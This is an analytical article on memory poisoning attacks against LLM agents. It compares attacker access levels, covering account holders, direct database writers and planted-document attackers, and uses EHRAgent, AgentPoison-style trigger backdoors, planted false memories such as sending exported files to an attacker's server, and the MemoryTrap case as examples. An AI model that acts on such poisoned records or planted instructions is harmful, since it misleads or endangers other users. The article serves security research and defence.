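# Attacking an AI agent's memory through an ordinary user account: what the attacker can reach, see and know

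## How an agent stores and reuses past interactions

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and uses tools, such as a database or a web browser, to carry out a user's task. Many agents keep a memory store, a lasting collection of records from earlier sessions, and consult it when a new task resembles an old one. In a memory poisoning attack, someone gets a false or harmful record into the store, and the agent later acts on it, often while serving another user.

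Early work assumed a powerful attacker. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) inserted harmful records directly into the memory stores of three agents. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that sending queries can be enough. The attacker asks questions like any other user, and the agent writes the harmful records. How far such an attacker gets depends on what a normal account lets them reach, see and know, which in turn depends on how the agent stores and reuses past interactions.

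### One question to a hospital-records agent

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built EHRAgent to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It is a good agent to follow here because several of the attack papers target it.

Suppose a clinician asks which drugs a certain patient received last month. The data are spread across many tables. The public dataset MIMIC-III, for example, has 26, covering about 46,000 patients. EHRAgent first prompts its language model for relevant background, for instance that drug names are in the prescriptions table. It then searches its memory for the four past questions most similar to the new one and retrieves the code that solved each. It puts these four examples, the background, table descriptions, tool definitions and the new question into one prompt. The model writes Python code, and a separate program runs it against the tables and returns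 any error messages so the model can try again, for up to ten rounds. EHRAgent saves successful cases in its memory as new records.

Long-term memory improves EHRAgent's accuracy, but less than its code-and-retry loop does. With GPT-4 as its model, the agent answered 58.97% of the MIMIC-III questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 51.73% when Shi and colleagues removed the long-term memory, and to 24.55% when they removed the code-and-retry loop.

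Later papers kept the name EHRAgent but changed the agent's memory. Dong and colleagues had it store every interaction, successful or not, because they argued that its users cannot easily judge the answers. Chen and colleagues found that almost any attack worked against a store of four records, so they added 700 more to make the test harder. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), which studies how to extract records rather than plant them, fixed the store at 200 records. Results reported for EHRAgent in different papers may therefore apply to rather different systems.

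### The loop in notation

Write the memory store as a set of pairs, each holding a past query and the agent's answer to it:

M = {(q₁, a₁), (q₂, a₂), …, (qₙ, aₙ)}

For EHRAgent the "answer" is the code. When a new query q arrives, a similarity function f scores it against every stored query, and the agent retrieves the k pairs with the highest scores:

E(q, M) = the k pairs (qᵢ, aᵢ) in M with the largest f(q, qᵢ)

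The prompt joins the system's fixed instructions C, the retrieved pairs and the new query. From it the model produces an answer, which the agent then carries out with its tools:

a = LLM(C + E(q, M) + q)

Last comes the write gate, the rule or model that decides whether to keep the interaction. Call it π:

if π(q, a) = 1, then M becomes M ∪ {(q, a)}; if π(q, a) = 0, M stays as it was

The agent uses the query, q, to select the examples, includes it in the prompt, and stores it as half of the new record. A user with an ordinary account chooses only q and any feedback the agent asks for. The model generates the other half of the record, a, so an attacker who can only send queries has to induce the agent to write the harmful part.

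The function f usually takes one of two forms. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another; the original EHRAgent retrieves the past questions with the smallest distance. The alternative starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures the angle between two such lists u and v:

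cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The choice of measure matters to an attacker because edit distance compares wording, while cosine similarity compares meaning. "Drugs given to patient 1042" and "drugs given to patient 1043" are one edit apart. "Which medicines did patient 1042 receive?" is many edits away from the first but has the same meaning.

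### Why a retrieved record changes the answer

Language models imitate examples in their prompts without any retraining. A model shown four questions, each answered with a piece of code, tends to answer a fifth with similar code. Agents retrieve past records to make use of this imitation, but it also means that a record pairing a plausible question with a corrupt answer can lead the model to give corrupt answers.

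Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents follow stored examples, using EHRAgent, a driving agent called AgentDriver and an agent that classifies network intrusions. The more a retrieved query resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call the experience-following property. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, also describes a strong tendency to follow past successes, which can cause errors when the context changes slightly.

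The correlation alone proves little, since similar questions often have similar right answers. Xiong and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, on AgentDriver, in which they kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own stored outputs with correct ones. Performance differed at once, so the content of the records affected performance. When the agent stored everything, the gap grew as errors entered memory and shaped later outputs, which were then stored too.

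The write gate decides how bad this gets. Xiong and colleagues started EHRAgent with 100 records, ran it on 2,392 tasks and compared four policies:

| Write gate | Accuracy of EHRAgent |
|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89% |
| Add everything | 13.04% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35% |
| Add only what matches the known correct answer | 38.86% |

Not every agent is so sensitive to what it stores. The intrusion classifier scored about 60% whether it stored everything or nothing. The bad records in these cases were accidental, but an attacker supplies the same kind of record on purpose and chooses which later questions it will resemble.

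### Memory, conversation and document collections

Agents also have short-term memory, which holds the text of the current task or conversation and disappears when the session ends. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that being able to read a longer conversation does not give a model long-term memory, because nothing automatically carries the text into future sessions. An attacker who misleads an agent within one conversation therefore has to start again in the next, unless the misleading text is stored in long-term memory, where it keeps affecting the agent after the attacker has logged off.

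Long-term memory also differs from the document collection behind retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. An agent reads from both in nearly the same way, and Chen and colleagues attack both with one method. But while documents such as a company's manuals change when somebody edits them, memory changes as people use the agent, so an attacker can tamper with it through ordinary use.

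A record can be a fact about the user, such as a preference or an ongoing project, rather than a query–answer pair. Assistants such as ChatGPT save facts of this kind. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing so: the assistant's own model calls a memory tool, or a separate program such as Mem0 processes the conversation and selects what to keep. The system still writes a record, retrieves it and uses it in a later answer, but the stored text is a rewritten version of what somebody typed.

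### Threat models

A threat model describes what the attacker wants and has to work with. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that a claim of security is often impossible to test without them. For memory attacks, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget, which gives four parts.

The attacker's goal may be to change the answer someone gets, as in Dong and colleagues' work, or to read other people's records. Access means the channels the attacker can act through, and knowledge means what they know about the model, the retriever and the store. Budget is how much computation or how many queries they can use. Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 attack queries for each target, depending on the dataset.

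Papers differ most in the attacker's access. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) defines the difference formally. An attacker with direct write access can put any text into the memory M, while a query-only attacker can add only records that the agent would itself store after a legitimate query. Pulipaka and colleagues study a third type, the external-content attacker, who has no account in the conversation and plants text in a document that the user later gives to the assistant.

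"White-box" and "black-box" describe what an attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, though they may be able to send queries. Gray-box covers everything between. Papers on agent memory use "black-box" much more loosely than "gray-box". Pulipaka and colleagues apply "black-box" to an attacker who plants documents. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* applies it to an account holder, and in one variant assumes that this person has worked out the similarity function f, which looks closer to gray-box by NIST's definitions. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone what the attacker can reach or exactly what they know.

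### Four success rates

An attack on memory can fail at several points, and four rates distinguish them. A victim query is a later, innocent query whose answer the attacker wants to change.

- **Injection success rate:** the share of attack queries that produce the intended malicious record.
- **Retrieval success rate:** the share of victim queries for which the agent retrieves a malicious record.
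- **Conditional attack success rate:** the share of victim queries answered as the attacker wants, counting only those where the agent retrieved a malicious record.
- **End-to-end attack success rate:** the share of all victim queries answered as the attacker wants.

Suppose an attacker sends a hospital agent 20 queries, and 18 of them leave the intended record in its memory, an injection success rate of 90%. Clinicians later ask 50 questions about the targeted patient. The agent retrieves a malicious record for 40 of them (80%) and gives the attacker's answer to 30 of those 40 (75%). Overall, the attack succeeds on 30 of the 50 questions, or 60%.

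Here 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, and the product rule holds as long as the attacker's answer never appears without a malicious record in the prompt. The injection rate is not a factor in the product because the retrieval rate already reflects which records got in. A high injection rate does not guarantee a high end-to-end success rate. Against EHRAgent on MIMIC-III, Dong and colleagues report 95.6% for injection and 57.0% end to end.

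Published labels do not match these definitions, and papers use "attack success rate" (ASR) for several different quantities. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) uses it for a successful write to memory, before any victim has asked the agent anything.

| Work | Label | What it counts | Nearest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ISR | Attack queries that yield the targeted reasoning | Injection |
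| Dong and colleagues | ASR | All victim queries whose answers contain the targeted reasoning | End-to-end |
| Gowda | ASR-R | Victim queries that retrieve at least one malicious record | Retrieval |
| Gowda | ASR-A | Harmful actions, given retrieval | Conditional |
| Gowda | ASR-T | ASR-R × ASR-A | End-to-end |
| Chen and colleagues | ASR-r | Test queries for which every retrieved record is malicious | Retrieval, but stricter |
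| Chen and colleagues | ASR-t | Test queries that end in real-world harm, such as a collision | End-to-end, but measured on the outcome |
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | ASR | Test cases in which the malicious instruction reaches memory | Injection |
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | RSR | Successful writes that influence a later answer | None; retrieval and use together |

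The conditional success rate can be misleading because the end-to-end rate is sometimes much lower. In one of Chen and colleagues' EHRAgent tests, the retrieval success rate (ASR-r) was 98.9% and the conditional rate was 97.9%. Multiplying these gives about 97%, but the measured end-to-end rate (ASR-t) was 58.3%. Pulipaka and colleagues report that retrieved memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of agent tests, but their end-to-end rate for such tests was at most 66%. Lin and colleagues warn against reading the conditional rate as the end-to-end rate.

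Even a clearly defined rate applies only to the threat model it was measured under. When Gowda tested the AgentPoison attack with plain victim queries, the agent retrieved a malicious record 25% of the time. When Gowda added the attacker's trigger phrase to each victim query, as Chen and colleagues' method specifies, the agent retrieved one every time. The higher rate requires someone to add that phrase to another person's query, which an attacker can't do through an ordinary account.

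## What an ordinary account allows and rules out

Some agents use graph-based memory, which stores facts as entities joined by relations, such as a patient joined to a drug. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) attacks this kind of memory by getting the system to store a false relation alongside a true one. The paper also gives a detailed definition of ordinary-interaction access, in which the attacker's only interface to the platform is a regular user account. The definition lists what that account can and can't do, and it applies equally well to memories that aren't graphs.

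### The definition, clause by clause

The attacker can send ordinary user messages, including false or manipulative ones, but these go through the same safety checks, rate limits and memory updates as any other user's messages. Any of these can stop an attack, because a safety filter may reject the message, a rate limit may cap how many variations the attacker can try, and the write gate may discard the interaction.

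An attacker with an ordinary account can't inspect or edit the store, so they can't confirm that a record arrived, correct one that the system stored badly, or delete a genuine record that competes with their own. They also can't call the retriever directly to see which records a likely victim query returns and in what order. They can only ask the agent a question and guess from its answer which records it retrieved.

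An ordinary account also gives no access to extraction logs. Where a separate program picks facts out of conversations, these logs may record which facts it kept and how it worded them. Without them, the attacker doesn't know what the system stored from their messages.

The attacker also cannot use hidden write interfaces, the programming functions through which an application adds records to its memory. They can still ask the agent in plain words to remember something, but the system determines whether and how to store it.

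Writing records directly into an agent's memory can leave different records from supplying plain text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded an outdated policy and its replacement into several memory systems. Sometimes they wrote both records in the system's own format, and sometimes they supplied plain text and left the system to work out that one policy had replaced the other. The memory program Mem0 kept the outdated policy in both cases, but added an expiry marker only when the records were written directly. The study had no attacker, but an account holder also can't be sure what the system will store from their text.

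The attacker cannot modify the victim's session or retrain the model, so the victim writes their own question and the model the provider deployed answers it.

Luo and colleagues also exclude attacks that compromise the memory's database, bypass authentication, tamper with training or steal other users' data. The last exclusion limits the attacker's goal more than their access, because *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* studies how to extract other people's records through ordinary questions.

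Dong and colleagues assume a shared memory store, but they suggest that an attacker could hijack an account if each user had a separate memory. Authentication matters here because a hijacker could speak as the victim, which goes beyond the access an ordinary account gives.

The definition does not specify how many accounts an attacker may hold, whether they can upload files, or whether the agent asks for feedback. Luo and colleagues' attack doesn't depend on any of these, because it is a single message from one account. These details vary between products and could matter a lot for other attacks.

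### Eight steps from the attacker's message to the victim's answer

Luo and colleagues write the memory before the attack as G₀ and the attacker's message as P. The system merges the message into memory and later answers the victim's query, q*, using whatever it retrieves:

G_P = Merge(G₀, P)

answer to the victim = f(q*, Retr(G_P, q*))

Here f is the language model. The attacker writes only P. They may predict q*, but the victim has to send it, and the system itself runs Merge and Retr in response to users' messages.

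The table below splits this process into eight steps for an agent with a shared store. "Controlled" means the attacker chooses the content, and "influenced" means the attacker's choices affect something the system produces. "Observed" and "hidden" describe whether the attacker can see the result.

| Step | Attacker's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a message | Controlled | The attacker writes it, subject to safety checks and rate limits |
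| Answer the attacker | Influenced, observed | The model writes the answer and the attacker reads it |
| Give feedback | Controlled, if the agent asks for it | The attacker can approve a harmful answer |
| Store the interaction | Influenced, hidden | The write gate or extraction program decides what to keep |
| Index the record | Influenced, hidden | The system computes an embedding or merges entities, using text that came from the attacker's interaction |
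| Retrieve records for the victim | Influenced, hidden | The attacker can make a record resemble likely questions, but the victim writes the question |
| Build the victim's prompt | Influenced, hidden | A malicious record can enter the prompt, but the attacker can't change the system's instructions or the victim's query |
| Answer the victim | Influenced, hidden | The agent gives its answer to the victim, not the attacker |

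In Dong and colleagues' threat model, the agent uses user feedback to decide whether to store an interaction, so an attacker can judge the malicious answer they wanted. In the write gate, π(q, a), the attacker chooses q, steers a and helps determine π. The paper's EHRAgent experiments did not test this advantage because that agent stored every interaction.

The attacker can't watch the system store a record, but they can ask a similar question later and check whether the answer has changed. If it has, the system probably stored, indexed and retrieved the record. If it hasn't, the attacker can't tell which of these steps failed, or whether the model ignored the record. Even a successful test from the attacker's account doesn't guarantee the same result for the victim, whose question may be worded differently and retrieve different records.

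### Attackers who write to the store directly

Chen and colleagues, whose attacker inserts a few records directly, write the poisoned database as:

D_poison(x) = D_clean ∪ A(x)

D_clean is the original database, x is a trigger (a short phrase the attacker has worked out in advance), and A(x) is the set of inserted records. Each inserted record pairs a normal question containing the trigger with a harmful action. The trigger must also be added to the victim's query, q, so the agent receives q ⊕ x, where ⊕ means inserting the phrase somewhere in the query.

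The attacker uses full access to the embedding model to search for a trigger phrase that moves any query containing it away from normal questions and close to the inserted records. Queries with the trigger should then retrieve malicious records, and other queries should work as usual. This makes the attack harder to notice, but it also means that the attack does not target people who type normal questions.

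Unlike an account holder, this attacker writes the whole record, so they don't have to make the model produce a harmful answer or get that answer past a write gate.

Chen and colleagues say such access could be realistic because an outside company may host the agent's memory, or because the agent may rely on an unverified knowledge base, where an attacker could plant text by editing a Wikipedia page. An attacker with access to the hosting company's database could write a record in any form, while one who edits Wikipedia can only plant text and wait for the agent to take it in.

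*SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence against memory poisoning, defines two types of attacker, the direct writer and the account holder. The direct writer can add entries without logging in, for example through a misconfigured database or a stolen backup with permission to append records, but can't change or delete existing entries. The account holder is a legitimate user who can get a limited number of crafted entries into memory through normal interactions.

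The defence uses a secret key held by the server to recognise records that came through the proper route. An attacker who writes directly to the memory store doesn't have the key, so their entries should fail the check. An account holder doesn't have it either, but their entries go through the system's own write path and would presumably pass. A signature can show that the agent stored a record in the normal way, but not that its content is true.

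Both attackers in *SMSR* know the embedding model and the retrieval mechanism, whereas the account holder Luo and colleagues describe doesn't know the retriever's parameters. Attackers with ordinary accounts can therefore differ in what they know about the memory system. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, treats direct control over stored content as stronger access than influence over the experiences an agent learns from.

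### Attackers who plant text and never speak as users

To describe their external-content attacker, Pulipaka and colleagues split a user's input into a query, q, and any attached material, d, such as a document, web page or email. The attacker changes only the attached material:

U* = (q, d ⊕ P(m))

Here m is the false memory the attacker wants the assistant to store, and P is a reusable pattern of instructions meant to make it do so. A marketing page might lead the assistant to remember that its user prefers a certain brand of drink. A more dangerous false memory might be that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular server.

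This attacker has no access to the model's weights, the system prompt, the memory writer, the retriever or the contents of memory. They are also absent from the later conversation in which the memory takes effect. But they can place text inside another user's input, which an ordinary account can't do. The poisoned memory belongs to the victim, so the attack doesn't require a memory store shared between users.

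*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* uses a similar threat model but states its limits more explicitly. The attacker can plant text in web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs, but cannot impersonate the user or send messages through the user channel. They don't know which model the agent uses or what its memory contains. The paper excludes attackers who act as users, as well as agents whose users share a memory store.

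The same paper identifies four ways in which an agent may write to memory, each of which asks something different of the attacker:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to save something. The attacker only needs to know that it responds to instructions in natural language.
- A standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to save relevant information. The attacker writes something that appears to qualify, without having to know the exact rule.
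- The agent summarises its history when the context window fills up or the session ends. The attacker chooses the length of the planted text so that it helps to trigger a summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill. The attacker needs to know that the agent does this, so that they can create a task worth saving.

An account holder could probably trigger all four in their own sessions. Whether this would affect anyone else depends on who shares the memory.

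The paper places the attackers it excludes, including those who act as users, under "stronger threat models". That is only partly right for account holders, because whether they are stronger than someone who plants malicious web pages depends on the system. If every user has a separate memory, an account holder can corrupt only their own, while a malicious web page can corrupt the memory of anyone whose agent reads it. If users share a memory but the agent never reads outside material, the account holder can reach that memory and the person planting web pages can't.

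Two more recent works also study attackers without accounts. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker publishes text and waits for an agent to find it. They cannot query, access or modify the victim's system, so they test the text on a memory store they built. In the benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker alters what a tool returns to the agent but cannot change users' requests or later tool results.

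### One label for different attackers

Luo and colleagues describe their attack as "black-box", and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* uses the same label for its threat model, but the two attackers have no capability in common. Luo and colleagues' attacker can only send messages from a user account. The other paper's attacker cannot do that and can only plant text in outside material, which ordinary-interaction access does not include. Luo and colleagues' attack also requires a shared store, which the other paper's threat model excludes.

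| Threat model | What the attacker can do | Does the attack need a shared store? | The work's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Send messages from a user account | Yes | Black-box, query-only |
| Dong and colleagues | Send queries, read answers and give feedback | Yes, unless the attacker takes over an account | Query-only |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Plant text in material that the user supplies | No | Black-box, external-content |
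| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | Plant text in outside material that the agent reads | No; the paper excludes shared stores | Black-box |
| Chen and colleagues | Insert records directly, with a trigger in the victim's query | No | Backdoor attack, with white-box access to the embedding model |

None of the "black-box" attackers can read the store, edit it directly or see inside the system. Knowing this does little to help a defender decide which route to protect. Giving each user a separate memory would block Luo and colleagues' attack on other users but wouldn't protect against a poisoned document. Removing instructions from web pages might stop some external-content attacks, but it wouldn't affect messages from account holders.

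The label "black box" can also apply to just one part of a system. In *InjecMEM* (2026), the memory system is a black box, but the attacker has white-box access to the language model. Gowda defines access without the label, ranking three levels in which direct writing includes query access and query access includes a single interaction. An external-content attacker doesn't fit this ranking, because they can't send queries but can reach people whom an account holder might not.

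### How a survey groups attacks by access

Lin and colleagues sort six attacks on the writing stage by the attacker's access. Four appear above, and the other two are MemoryGraft, which plants false examples of past successes for the agent to imitate, and eTAMP, which manipulates web pages that the agent visits. The last column of the table below applies Luo and colleagues' definition to each attack and is not part of Lin and colleagues' survey.

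| Attack | Access, as Lin and colleagues label it | When the attack takes effect | Possible from an ordinary account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Corpus write | The query contains the trigger | No |
| *InjecMEM* | Single interaction | Someone asks about the chosen topic | Yes, but the attacker also needs white-box access to the model |
| Dong and colleagues | Query-only | The query contains the chosen term, such as a patient's ID | Yes |
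| MemoryGraft | Ingestion artifact | The agent retrieves the false example, with no special trigger | Only if users can submit the material through their accounts |
| eTAMP | Environment only | The agent has read the manipulated page | No |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | External document | A later session uses the false memory | No |

These labels are more informative than a division into black-box and white-box, but they still mix different things. "Query-only" describes the attacker's channel, while "single interaction" describes how often they can use it. An attack that consists of one chat message fits both labels. *InjecMEM* is even harder to place because its attacker can send the prompt directly or through a compromised tool, and an ordinary account gives no control over the tool.

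This grouping omits Luo and colleagues' attack, even though it needs only an ordinary account. Lin and colleagues discuss it under storage because it exploits the way the system merges new relations with old ones. Anyone looking for attacks an account holder could carry out would therefore have to check more than one stage of the survey.

Shen and colleagues use a simpler test based on whether an attack needs write access. They say that MemoryGraft needs it and Dong and colleagues' attack doesn't, but note that in both cases the agent performs the write. "Write access" in their comparison therefore doesn't always mean the ability to edit the database. They also name the attacker as the author of the record in Dong and colleagues' attack, although the agent generates the harmful answer. This makes sense for tracing responsibility, but a log of who performed the write would list the agent.

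### Whether OWASP separates levels of access

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, lists memory poisoning first. The guide distinguishes short-term from long-term memory and isolated from shared memory, but it doesn't sort attackers by their access. According to the guide, prompt injection can affect an isolated memory, while a shared one may allow "users to affect other users".

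In one of the guide's examples, an attacker repeatedly puts the claim that chartered flights are free into an AI travel agent's memory. A customer could probably do this in conversation. In another, an attacker corrupts a customer-service system's shared memory with false refund policies. The example doesn't specify whether the attacker does this by chatting with the agent, planting a document or editing the database, and each method would call for a different defence.

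Memory and context poisoning also has its own entry, ASI06, in the top ten risks for agents that OWASP (2025) announced in December 2025. An early draft of the entry, *ASI06*, came closer to separating the routes. Its examples included false information on a wiki, malicious files uploaded straight to the database, and documents that users upload during normal use. It also described an attacker who notices that several accounts share a context and then adds false information through the chat interface. This is ordinary-interaction access, though the draft did not call it that. The draft also did not rank its examples by the access they require.

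In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry later illustrated it with MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. The case began outside the user account, with a malicious code repository. A developer copied the repository, let the agent help and approved the installation of packages that the code needed. The malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory, its system prompt and the settings for scripts that run automatically, and it affected later sessions and other projects. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, responded by removing user memories from the system prompt.

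The co-lead considers this a clear example of ASI06 because the system kept trusting the attacker's content over time. The attacker needed the developer to approve an installation but did not need an account in the developer's session. Installing a package can run code on the developer's computer, so this route is more powerful than the planted text that Pulipaka and colleagues study.

MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, instead focuses its definition in *AI Agent Context Poisoning* on prompting a model to add instructions or preferences to memory, or prompting one that reuses earlier messages in a conversation. This fits an account holder well, but the definition doesn't specify who supplies the prompt, so it could also cover instructions in a document.

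OWASP's guide recommends stronger authentication for access to memory, which can keep outsiders from writing to the database but won't stop an attacker who has logged in legitimately. It also recommends isolating sessions, which can prevent one user's messages from affecting another user. Isolation offers much less protection when the victim's own agent reads a poisoned document and saves a false memory about the victim.

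## When one user's memory can reach another user

An ordinary account can change another user's answers only if the agent searches the same memory store for both people. Let r be the malicious record and q* the victim's query. With a shared store M, the attacker's messages add r to M, and the agent can later retrieve it for the victim:

r ∈ M, so r may be in E(q*, M)

If each user has a separate store, the same messages add r only to the attacker's store, M_A. For the victim, the agent searches M_V:

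r ∈ M_A but r ∉ M_V, so r cannot be in E(q*, M_V)

However closely r resembles the victim's question, the retrieval success rate for the victim is then zero.

A store can also serve a limited group, such as a company or a project team. An attacker then needs an account inside the group and can reach only its members.

### The case for shared stores

Dong and colleagues defend their assumption of a shared store by arguing that such stores are common. They reason that an agent needs many records from varied uses to perform well, and they cite six agent frameworks as examples. These include EHRAgent, the planning agent RAP and a driving agent, all research systems that their developers tested on benchmark tasks. A single memory is the natural choice for a benchmark, so its use there is weak evidence of how a company would store the records of thousands of customers.

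Their commercial example is ChatGPT, whose setting "Improve the model for everyone" they describe as "enabling all users to share their saved memories". But according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, that setting determines whether OpenAI may use a person's conversations to train its models. Memory determines how ChatGPT personalises its responses, and OpenAI calls the two "separate settings". This documentation describes the current product, so it can't prove what the setting did in 2025, but it doesn't support the claim.

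One user's memory could still influence other people indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting that allows this is on. A false statement could end up in the training data of a later model that everyone uses. But the attacker would depend on OpenAI to select that text and on training to preserve its effect, and could not use this route to put a chosen record into a particular victim's prompt. This would be an attack on training data, which Luo and colleagues exclude from their definition of ordinary-interaction access.

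Dong and colleagues also list ChatGPT among products where user feedback helps decide what the agent stores. But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* again describes training rather than memory storage. If someone rates a response, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if that person has opted out of training.

### Isolation in ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0

In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed memory isolation in ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Mem0, then presented an attack that extracts memories through a malicious tool. They found that all three systems tie each user's long-term memory to an identifier and enforce access controls when they retrieve records.

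OpenAI's documents agree with the survey. For ChatGPT Business, OpenAI says that memories belong to individual accounts and that users cannot transfer them, even to colleagues in the same workspace. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* adds that members can share particular chats but don't automatically see each other's private history. OpenAI lists the sources of a user's memory as that user's past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps. The list doesn't include other people's memories, although a connected app such as Gmail can bring in text that other people wrote.

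Gao and colleagues report that Claude's memories are private to each account. Within an account, Anthropic gives each project its own memory space. On Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an owner turns it on.

Mem0 is a component that developers build into their own agents, so its separation of users depends partly on how the developer defines a user. It can label records by user, agent, session and application, and according to Gao and colleagues, a search for one user's identifier never returns another user's memories. But if a hospital gave all its clinicians one identifier, they would share one memory store.

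Gao and colleagues conclude that isolating users' memories makes it impossible for one user to extract another's records by asking questions. By the same logic, isolation would also block Dong and colleagues' attack on other users, which assumes that users share a memory. ChatGPT and Claude therefore don't fit that assumption, at least in ordinary personal use. Systems whose operators want users to share memory are better candidates for the attack.

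### Where operators share memory on purpose

In a shared ChatGPT project, collaborators share files, instructions and conversation history. A project can also have project-only memory, which lets its chats refer to one another but not to conversations outside the project. If this includes chats by different collaborators, a false statement by one could affect ChatGPT's answers to another. The attacker would need an invitation to the project, and the other members could read what the attacker wrote.

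Clinical and support agents also have reasons to share memory between users. Code that answers one clinician's question may answer a colleague's, and a support agent that has learned how to handle an unusual refund could help the next customer who needs one faster. Companies may also run several agents that depend on the same records. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) give the example of a support agent whose change to a billing record affects a planning agent's schedule and a compliance system's audit trail. They built MemClaw, a commercial memory service for such groups of agents.

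In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much pooling memory across users improves an agent, using a system called ShareMem. It shares experience, meaning procedures for carrying out tasks, but keeps preferences with the user who expressed them. Employees might share a way to structure a program, for example, while each keeps their own naming convention.

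After a task, a language model turns what happened into a reusable procedure and updates the user's own collection. If the model accepts a change, a second step determines how to merge it into the shared pool. For a new task, the agent retrieves up to five procedures in total from the user's collection and the shared pool, but it looks up preferences only in the current user's memory.

Hu and colleagues ran the system with four language models on three benchmarks. Mind2Web tests steps on real websites, VitaBench 2.0 tests personalised help with deliveries, in-store services and travel, and MemoryCode tests whether a model follows coding instructions from earlier sessions. The scores below are for one of the models, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a scale of 0 to 100:

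| Memory available to the agent | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90 | 6.96 | 2.58 |
| User's own preferences | Not applicable | 26.93 | 59.84 |
| User's own preferences and experience | 43.06 (experience only) | 26.93 | 66.41 |
| The same, plus shared experience (ShareMem) | 47.16 | 29.10 | 69.32 |
| The same, plus other users' preferences | Not applicable | 25.90 | 67.38 |

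Shared experience improved the scores of all four models, adding 2.35 to 4.10 points on Mind2Web, 1.25 to 2.46 on VitaBench 2.0 and 0.16 to 2.91 on MemoryCode. These gains support Dong and colleagues' argument that operators have a performance reason to pool records, but most of the benefit of memory came from the user's own history. The Mind2Web test also favoured sharing, because Hu and colleagues removed each user's own experience of the website being tested. They found that sharing helps most when a user has little relevant experience.

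When the agent could see other users' preferences, labelled as hints, as well as the current user's, average scores on VitaBench 2.0 and MemoryCode were lower than ShareMem's for every model. With Gemma 4-26B, the MemoryCode score was 50.05, compared with 56.91 when the agent had only the current user's preferences.

ShareMem prevents one user from reading another's preferences, but an attacker still has a route to other users because a procedure learned from one user's task can guide another user's agent. A malicious procedure would have to get through both rounds of editing and, in the VitaBench setup, come from a fully successful task. But Hu and colleagues designed the editing to remove duplicates and personal details, and a harmful procedure needn't be a duplicate or contain personal details.

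### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can also cause errors even when no user is malicious. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "unintentional cross-user contamination" for cases where an agent keeps something that was right for one user and wrongly applies it to another.

In one example, a user asks EHRAgent for the five most frequent lab tests and adds that, for a clinical dashboard, microbiology cultures should count as lab tests. The agent writes code that searches both kinds of record. Later, another user makes the same request without the instruction about cultures. The agent reuses the code and gives the wrong list.

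Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such special instructions and paired each with up to three later tasks, choosing only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the contamination. They ran each pair three times with GPT-4o. For EHRAgent, they used two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. They also tested an agent in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could see all users' full conversation history.

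They then added a defence in which a language model rewrote each interaction before the agent saved it. The model removed instructions that applied only to the original user, or saved nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest.

| Test | What users share | Contaminated runs | Contaminated runs with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | Questions, background knowledge and code | 59.6% | 41% |
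| EHRAgent, eICU | Questions, background knowledge and code | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | Conversation history | 57.4% | 6% |

These figures don't estimate how often contamination would happen in a real hospital or office. In the EHRAgent tests, the store held only five records, and the agent retrieved four of them for each question. Choosing four at random would have included the contaminating record 80% of the time, and Yang and colleagues deliberately made the paired questions similar so that the agent would retrieve it. The EHRAgent results therefore show that a contaminating record often spoils the answer once it is retrieved, but not how often an agent would retrieve it from among hundreds of competing records.

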